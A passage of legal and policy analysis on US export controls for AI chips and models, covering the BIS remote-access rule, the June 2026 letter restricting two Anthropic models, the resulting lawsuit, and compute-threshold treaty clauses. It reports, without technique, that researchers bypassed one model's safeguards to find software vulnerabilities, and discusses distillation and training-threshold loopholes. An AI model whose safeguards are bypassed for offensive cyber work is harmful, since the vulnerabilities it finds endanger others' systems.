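The end-use control also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs a licence for the change, even if another firm imported the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that sellers must warn their customers about this. BIS may also send "is-informed" letters where it sees an unacceptable risk of the forbidden use.

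A data centre in the United States can rent chips to the same Chinese company without triggering section 744.24, because nobody has exported them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in the National Law Review, points out this limit. The section leaves a strange incentive to rent from American data centres, though other end-use controls may still apply.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. National Law Review made the conversion using approximate TPP figures:

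| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

The threshold allows 757 H100s, which total 11,984,824 TPP, but one more brings the total to 12,000,656, which exceeds it. It allows fewer than a third as many B300s. As chips improve, the threshold will apply to installations with fewer and fewer chips unless BIS raises it.

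The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer buy chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS never enforced the rule and has now repealed it, together with its entry for model weights. The Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to each customer, whereas the new rule counts the computing power that restricted companies can use.

TPP is a measure of speed, so neither figure measures the total compute used in training. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and about four times as many in a year. A developer just under the threshold could therefore train a larger model than one just over it by running its chips for longer.

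An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because "linked data centres" count together if physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each therefore count as one with about 12.7 million TPP.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether to add together the TPP provided to several customers. If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, it provides about 4.7 million TPP to each and 14.2 million in total. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, which favours using the total. A cautious operator would do so until BIS gives an answer.

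The opposite arrangement leaves a bigger gap. One Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, each below the threshold. If the company joined the chips into one training system, the sites might become "linked", but the operators might not know this.

### When the data centre will not answer

Under most catch-all controls, BIS may later use a red flag as evidence to argue that a seller had knowledge. Under section 744.24, however, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

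Under the May 2025 guidance, a cloud provider's failure to disclose its users was only a red flag. The new presumption addresses a weakness of a knowledge test, under which a seller can benefit from learning little. It also makes an honest data centre's privacy policy a reason to withhold chips. For example, a hospital group that refuses to let its cloud provider disclose its name may have no connection with China, but the chip seller could not confirm this.

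Exporters may have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. BIS reads "for" a company in a listed country to include customers elsewhere that train models for such a company, take part in the training, or provide it with models. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank. The chip seller needs a licence if it knows about the bank, in the usual broad sense of "knows". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that exporters will have to investigate much more distant customers than before.

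### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use large numbers of AI chips to choose which products or posts to show each user. Section 744.24 requires no licence if the data centre provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the exporter files a report with BIS. These are systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. WilmerHale notes that a system designed or used to generate new content does not qualify.

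The drafters have reused the exclusive-use reading from *Lachman*, but with the opposite effect. There, it would have freed the control panel from export controls because the panel had a second use. Here, a second use ends the exemption, so adding one does not help a company avoid the controls.

The exemption is strict, and its limits are unclear. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s abroad and uses 950 for product recommendations and 50 for a chatbot that writes replies to customers. The chatbot uses less than 800,000 TPP, far below the threshold. But on a literal reading, the exemption fails for all 1,000 chips because the data centre no longer provides computing power only for recommendations. The retailer could move the chatbot to a separate provider, but the rule doesn't make clear whether that would be enough if the systems remained connected. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*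 (2026) includes the details of this exemption among the rule's open questions.

The exemption is also difficult to check because it depends on software, while the licence requirement depends on hardware. A retailer could be running a recommender when an inspector visits and load a language model onto the same chips the next day. The design part of the definition will not help much unless someone also monitors use.

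### Countries where chips go missing

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks chips in these countries are unusually likely to end up with forbidden users. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

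The country requirement is blunter than section 744.24 but easier to apply. The seller can tell from the shipping address that it needs a licence to supply a Thai university, and BIS receives an application even if nobody suspects the university of anything. Both controls can apply to one sale. A sale to a Malaysian data centre owned by an American company could be exempt from the country requirement and still need a licence because of the data centre's Chinese customers.

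### Is renting computing power an export?

Export law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its calculations. According to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that computing services are outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014.

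BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the export control statute to remote access through cloud services. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the change, and the firm doubts whether the existing statute supports every part of the new rule.

BIS's position is strongest when a seller ships chips to a data centre that already has large Chinese customers. The shipment is an export whether or not renting out the chips' computing power is one, so BIS can regulate the sale without deciding whether computing power is an "item". Catch-all controls have always depended on what will happen to goods after they arrive.

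The harder case is an operator that already owns its chips and signs a contract with a new customer in Beijing. The chips don't move, and the operator keeps possession of them. BIS treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", which its May 2025 statement had already defined as a change in end use or end user. That definition gives BIS a reasonable textual argument, but it is hard to see why taking on a customer would transfer the chips now when it was an unregulated service in 2009.

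Since November 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another listed country. BIS now maintains that this phrase has always covered not only chips that such a company receives, but also chips it buys for use elsewhere and chips in a data centre where it is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises firms that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

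National Law Review mocks this as the discovery of a prohibition that had supposedly always existed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres contestable. The phrase "for an entity" can support the wider reading, particularly when a Chinese company pays for the chips, but it gives less support for the 50% test.

The May 2025 statement also counts against BIS. It dealt directly with chips for cloud providers that trained models for Chinese companies, and tied the licence requirement to weapons or military-intelligence uses. If section 744.23 already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user, much of that condition was unnecessary. BIS could answer that it described some catch-alls in the statement and did not claim to cover every rule.

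The court decisions on "specially designed" partly support each side. In *Lachman*, the First Circuit held exporters to the best reading of a published regulation even though some officials had explained it differently. But those officials had spoken informally, whereas lawyers widely cited BIS's opinions on cloud computing. A prosecutor would also have to prove that a data centre's supplier knew in 2024 that its conduct was illegal, and the *Pulungan* court would not infer such knowledge from a general sense of wrongdoing. BIS can impose civil penalties without that proof, so the immediate danger for companies is probably a fine.

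Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies in the listed countries must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although the 12,000,000 threshold is the obvious candidate. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS four weeks to clarify the requirement before the licences are due. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the rule in its original form.

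## The end-use letter that restricted two AI models in June 2026

BIS measures chips by how fast they calculate. In January 2025 it also created a list entry for AI models, 4E091, based on how much computation was used to train them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, by sending it an is-informed letter under a catch-all for military intelligence. The department did not use 4E091, although the entry was still in the regulations.

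### The list entry for model weights

Entry 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights are kept private) if training took 10²⁶ operations or more. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS believed no existing model had reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

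The entry did not cover published weights. It excluded closed models built on published ones if the added training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

Suppose the largest published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The entry would then have applied to four closed models as follows:

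| Closed model | Training operations | Result under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Exempt, because a published model took more |
| Trained from scratch, then fine-tuned | 1.9 × 10²⁶ + 0.3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled, because fine-tuning counts |
| Built on the published model | 2 × 10²⁶ + 0.15 × 10²⁶ | Exempt, because the added training is under 10% |
| Built on the published model | 2 × 10²⁶ + 0.4 × 10²⁶ | Controlled, because the added training is over 10% |

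The limit could rise without a decision by BIS. If another developer published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, all four models in the table would be exempt. Presumably BIS saw little point in controlling a weaker model when anyone could download a stronger one. That reasoning holds only if more training compute makes a stronger model.

An exporter would have needed a licence to send listed weights to any country, and BIS would normally have refused licences for countries outside a group of partners. The entry also applied to weights that foreign developers had trained on certain chips subject to the EAR.

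BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had pointed out, although some lawyers who wrote about the events of June 2026 treated it as already gone. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier, found in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally rescinded it. BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in the rule on remote access that Morrison Foerster and others have analysed.

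Even if BIS had been enforcing 4E091 in June, the entry would have done little to restrict ordinary customers. The weights stay on the servers that run the model, and a customer abroad sends questions and gets answers back. A programmer in Toronto could still have used the model over the internet, even though the entry could have stopped Anthropic from copying the weights to a data centre there.

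### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

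At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States.

The letter formally imposed a licence requirement, like the one Consarc received for its furnaces in 1990, but a licence was of little practical use to Anthropic. Consarc had one customer, whereas Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, which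 had been testing the two models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

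Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. That order makes sense for a control based on end users, because officials can vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

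The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's public statement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He was describing approval of a product, whereas a licensing officer normally approves a transaction with a particular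 customer.

### The two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the text of the letter on 16 June, making its legal basis public. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in an analysis carried by Mondaq.

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send is-informed letters where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. BIS did not need a training compute threshold or any other parameter to use it.

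The other ground is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An interim control by letter avoids most of the slow process that Congress ordered in the same Act for identifying such technologies.

The government could use each provision to cover a weakness in the other. Section 744.22(b) supports a private letter with immediate effect but is tied to certain countries, while the statute, as Mayer Brown summarises it, has no such country limit. Both still require Anthropic to be exporting, re-exporting or transferring something that export law covers. If answering a customer's questions doesn't count as any of these, neither provision supports the part of the letter that affected nearly everyone.

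### Every foreign person, and no stated use

The countries in section 744.22 include China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied to every foreign person, which under the EAR means anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The government can reply that section 744.22(b) covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Canada, so a control limited to customers in China would be easy to avoid. This risk justifies some concern about users in other countries, but not the line the letter drew. The letter left Americans free to use the models, and the same officer could borrow an American's account.

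A second objection is that the letter did not identify a use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The government's letters to Nvidia had at least cited military use or a Chinese supercomputer, but its letter to Anthropic named only two products, with no suspect buyer or project.

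Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities give the finding of unacceptable risk a factual basis. The threshold for such a finding is also low. But the way the dispute ended fits poorly with an end-use control. An exporter normally settles such a concern by showing who the customer is and how they will use the product. Anthropic settled it for Fable 5 by changing the product, and the model then became available to the general public again.

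The classifier had some bearing on end use, because better safeguards reduce what a hostile intelligence service could get from the model. But the connection is indirect, and the same would be true of any product that someone might misuse. Anthropic itself called what had happened a recall.

### Whether access is a "release"

Export law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco gave controlled weights to a French colleague in the same office, the law might treat this as an export to France.

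The letter covered both kinds of export, "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign national.

For employees who handle the weights, "release" is a reasonable description. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law because they are the actual technology. He adds that a control on weights could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

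Customers never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions on cloud computing and the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, also count against treating access as an export.

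Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access to a model amounts to release because a determined user can copy much of what makes the model valuable through distillation. This involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

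The essay answers by comparing access to a model with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The EAR's definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, although an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code that programmers wrote. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one.

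The comparison is good but incomplete. If Anthropic's warnings are right, competitors already practise distillation, and the government could treat an organised campaign of millions of questions differently from a remote possibility. That would support a control on mass querying, but not a rule that treats a Canadian programmer's request for help with a spreadsheet as the release of a model.

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, based on the model's outputs. The EAR covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If a model wrote instructions for building such software, those instructions might be "technology", and the user would plainly have received them. This argument avoids the difficulty about release, but it does not match Commerce's letter, which required a licence for the models themselves and did not specify any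 controlled item that they would help to make. The letter also applied to every future answer, including recipes and tax advice.

Anthropic had another possible defence in section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts widely disseminated software. That might have helped with Fable 5, which the public could use, but hardly with Mythos 5. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because Anthropic could hardly have disseminated a model to customers who never received it.

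### The government's case

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's account that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks claimed that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that export controls were a reluctant last resort.

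If he was right about the danger, a fast order was defensible. A company selling a product has a reason to play down its faults, and waiting for a new regulation would have left the model open to hostile users for months.

Anthropic disputes the danger. It reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it names from its tests could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and has a stake in the result. It also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found them extraordinarily strong. According to The Next Web, the government had not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, which left outsiders with little evidence for Sacks's stronger claim.

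On 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, meaning that export law could cover weights and perhaps dangerous outputs. He thought it far from clear that remote use of a model was an export, and concluded that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution against inadequate safeguards. The order would then depend on whether the safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute. He also called the letter "standardless".

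Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having power over dangerous models. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if an independent assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

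The only court challenge on the public record came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform around Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued Lutnick and other defendants in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

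Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no export classification covered access to models in the cloud. The second point may be correct, but it is a weak argument against a catch-all control, which can apply to an item whatever its classification, so Legion needed to show that access was not an export.

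The complaint also relied on a law that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from economic sanctions. That protection limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. Commerce had cited a different statute that lacks this limit, so this argument also faced an obstacle.

Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore left open whether access to a model is an export. A letter that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, and BIS could send another on the same grounds. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he sued because nothing would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

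### What another developer could learn from the letter

The catch-all control took effect quickly. Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday and withdrew them that Friday. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, gave exporters four months to prepare, and the government abandoned it before that period ended.

The letter also cut off Americans, although Commerce had restricted only foreign users, because nobody could separate the two groups in time. A list entry can have similar side effects, but the government usually gives notice and asks for comments, and someone would probably have pointed out that AI companies do not verify users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, now recommends that developers consider whether they need controls for users' nationality.

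The letter bound only one developer, Anthropic. If a competitor discovered in July that users could get past the safeguards on its own new model, the letter would not help it decide whether to withdraw the model. The letter set no limit on training compute, no maximum score on a test of hacking ability and no measure of how serious a bypass must be. Mayer Brown can read the letter broadly, as a claim over AI models and cloud access in general, or narrowly, as a response to the offensive output of two models. A competitor with foreign engineers and customers would need a licence for much of its business under the broad reading, but perhaps for none of it under the narrow one.

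Anthropic argued that treating every narrow bypass the same way would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent them all. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. It may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but it did not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that Commerce could explain the threat, what steps would remove it, and how likely similar orders were for other models.

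Without such an explanation, people looked for other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the label was right. This does not show that Lutnick acted out of hostility. But the letter was secret, and outsiders had no published test they could use to compare Fable 5 with its competitors.

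Other developers could still respond by consulting officials before a release. On 26 June another AI company announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step. Other developers could not have told from this example when the government would make a similar request.

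Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can find the technique. The bypass in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. Someone would still have to decide what score justified withdrawing a model, and a government would be unwise to leave that decision entirely to the companies selling the models.

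### A public alternative in category 0Y521

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use category 0Y521, a temporary part of the control list for items that BIS wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. In January 2020, BIS placed the software for analysing geospatial imagery there.

An entry in 0Y521 is public and applies to every exporter. If BIS described the models that worried it in one, each developer could compare its own model with the description, and customers such as Legion would know which products might become unavailable. The description could use something other than a number, such as the combination of a design clause and a list of technical features that BIS used for the geospatial software.

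This approach would be slower and less precise. Mayer Brown assumes that BIS would first identify the technical parameters that the models of concern have in common. BIS could hardly have done that in the three days between the release of Fable 5 and the letter, and it might have struggled to write such a description at all. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a rule based on a parameter such as training compute would treat them alike, although the complaint in June was about the safeguards on one of them.

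BIS could first send a letter and then, after a few weeks, publish an entry, much as it did for AI chips in 2022. But the entry would still require a licence only for exports, re-exports and transfers, so a customer who types a question into a listed model could still argue that only an answer has left the country.

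## Could such clauses back up a numerical definition of frontier AI?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter, without using a number. An international agreement could start from a number instead. It might reserve all training above 10²⁵ operations to an international consortium, and add wording about purpose or design to cover the systems that the number misses. The argument for the extra wording has four premises:

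1. Some models trained below the line will be as capable as models trained above it.
2. Wording about purpose or design would cover those models.
3. Officials could prove the purpose or the design.
4. The burden on permitted work would be acceptable.

The second and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together, because wording broad enough to cover every dangerous small model will probably cover many harmless ones too.

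### What a compute threshold misses

The evidence for the first premise is strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the estimate holds, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations when governments sign an agreement would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after.

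Negotiators could plan for a steady decline. *Keep the Future Human*, another proposal for limiting AI, would let an international agency lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture used in today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. This loophole works only if regulators don't check unreleased models. An agreement could ban unreleased models above the threshold too, but developers could still use teachers trained before it took effect. Scher and colleagues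 count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of them have public weights.

Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by rewarding good answers. A threshold can count this post-training, so it is a gap only in definitions that leave it out. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of older models.

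Compute used for inference (running a finished model) is harder to include. A model often does better if it can work on a problem for longer or try many solutions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, although many techniques at the time stopped helping after a certain point. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the thresholds it compared attached any duty to inference.

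*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and its inference compute, though it calls this measure imperfect. With equal weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would score the same as one trained with 10²⁶ if it used 100 times as much inference compute per task. The measure would also be awkward in a treaty because customers often decide how much inference to pay for. A developer could sell a model that was within the legal limit, and a customer could then exceed the limit by running it with more inference compute.

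*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) goes further and doubts that larger initial training runs are still the main source of progress, though it acknowledges that others disagree. The first premise requires only that some developers can reach the same ability in other ways, so it does not depend on who is right.

Distributed training is a different problem. A developer spreads one large run over many small clusters of chips that nobody monitors, which *The Closing Window* (2026) treats as one of the main ways around a training limit. If the total compute is still above the threshold, the definition already covers the run, and a design clause would not help inspectors find it.

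### Second tests in existing law

The European Union's AI Act combines a number with an official decision. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities carries "systemic risk" and therefore extra duties. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Under *Article 52*, the developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, but must prove it.

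The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Recital 111* presents this power as a complement to the threshold. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and whether the model handles text, images or other formats.

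None of these criteria concerns what the developer intended, so the Commission could designate a small distilled model without evidence of intent, provided it knew the model existed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Artificial Intelligence Act's *Annex XIII*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exception covers an unreleased teacher model, so an agreement that reserved the frontier would need a wider definition. It would also need to guard more carefully against mistaken designations, because designation would stop the project, whereas in the EU it brings duties.

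New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, included a test based on a model's origin. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million and, according to a client alert on JD Supra, models distilled from one of these at a compute cost above $5 million. An official could have applied this test using training records, without having to determine the developer's intent.

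The $5 million minimum would have exempted many small models. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer that needed only 2 × 10²³ operations would have spent about $280,000.

The distillation wording never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final amendment removed both the distillation test and the dollar threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates that amendment to 27 March 2026, and the Act applies from 1 January 2027. Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was objecting to the bill's treatment of large models in general, so her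 complaint is weak evidence against the distillation wording in particular.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. It still refers to design and intent, but for narrower purposes. A frontier model must be "designed for generality of output", which excludes specialised models. A developer that has started training also comes under the Act if it "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. That intention is fairly easy to prove, because a company has to reserve the chips in advance.

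### Purpose and design in the treaty proposals

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They also favour numerical caps because these avoid disputes over what words mean.

The draft contains a purpose-based ban. Under Article I, governments may not develop or seek to develop superintelligence "by any means", and must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Together with the draft's numerical limits, this resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a broad ban with schedules of specific chemicals. But the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model could match everything now on the market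 and still fall far short of that, so Article I alone would not cover today's frontier models.

Article II links the ban to the numerical limits by providing that unauthorised development beyond them "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Unlike a catch-all, this presumption of purpose is based on the breach of a limit, so it does not cover models below the limits.

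Article XII lets governments act against work aimed at superintelligence, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that this includes "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if other methods fail. Read literally, the presumption would treat a company as aiming at superintelligence even if it exceeded the limits only because it miscounted its computing operations. The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out an attack on a company for that mistake.

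Article VIII has the nearest thing to a design clause, a restriction on research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". It also restricts methods that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for highly capable general systems, whatever the researcher's motive. The design wording therefore adds little, because the second restriction would probably cover most methods worth using for evasion.

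The draft also defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations" and includes chips that could be effectively repurposed for them. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. For monitoring, they rely on a cluster's total capacity, and owners must declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also uses numerical thresholds. A forum post containing the draft text gives a ban above 10²⁴ operations and regulation above 10²¹, and describes compute as a proxy for capability.

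*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes the plan's licensing system, which national regulators would run with some independence from politicians. One of the plan's conditions is that no AI should improve other AIs. The blogger starship006 (2024) considers the conditions costly and likely to be unpopular.

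To narrow the condition on self-improvement, the plan defined "found systems" as AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to code that people write. The definition depends on how a system was made, so training records would usually show whether it applied. But a reader of the plan asked whether it would include nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT. It would include every modern language model, so defining frontier AI would also require a measure of ability or scale.

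### Four sample clauses

The following clauses are illustrations and do not come from any government or treaty proposal. They assume an agreement that reserves training above 10²⁵ operations for a consortium. In them, "reserved ability" means performance across many kinds of task at or above a level that the agreement's technical body sets and publishes.

Illustrative design clause:

> No one outside the consortium may develop a model specially designed for reserved ability. A model is specially designed for reserved ability if its developer intends it to have that ability and it does.

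This follows the First Circuit's test in *Lachman*.

Illustrative supplier catch-all:

> A supplier needs a licence to provide chips, computing power or model weights if it knows the customer will use them, alone or with other resources, to train a model that is above the numerical threshold or has reserved ability.

"Knows" has the same meaning here as in the EAR.

Illustrative official notice:

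> The technical body may notify a developer that a model or training run is reserved if it finds an unacceptable risk that the model has or will have reserved ability. The developer must then suspend work on it.

Illustrative purpose-based ban:

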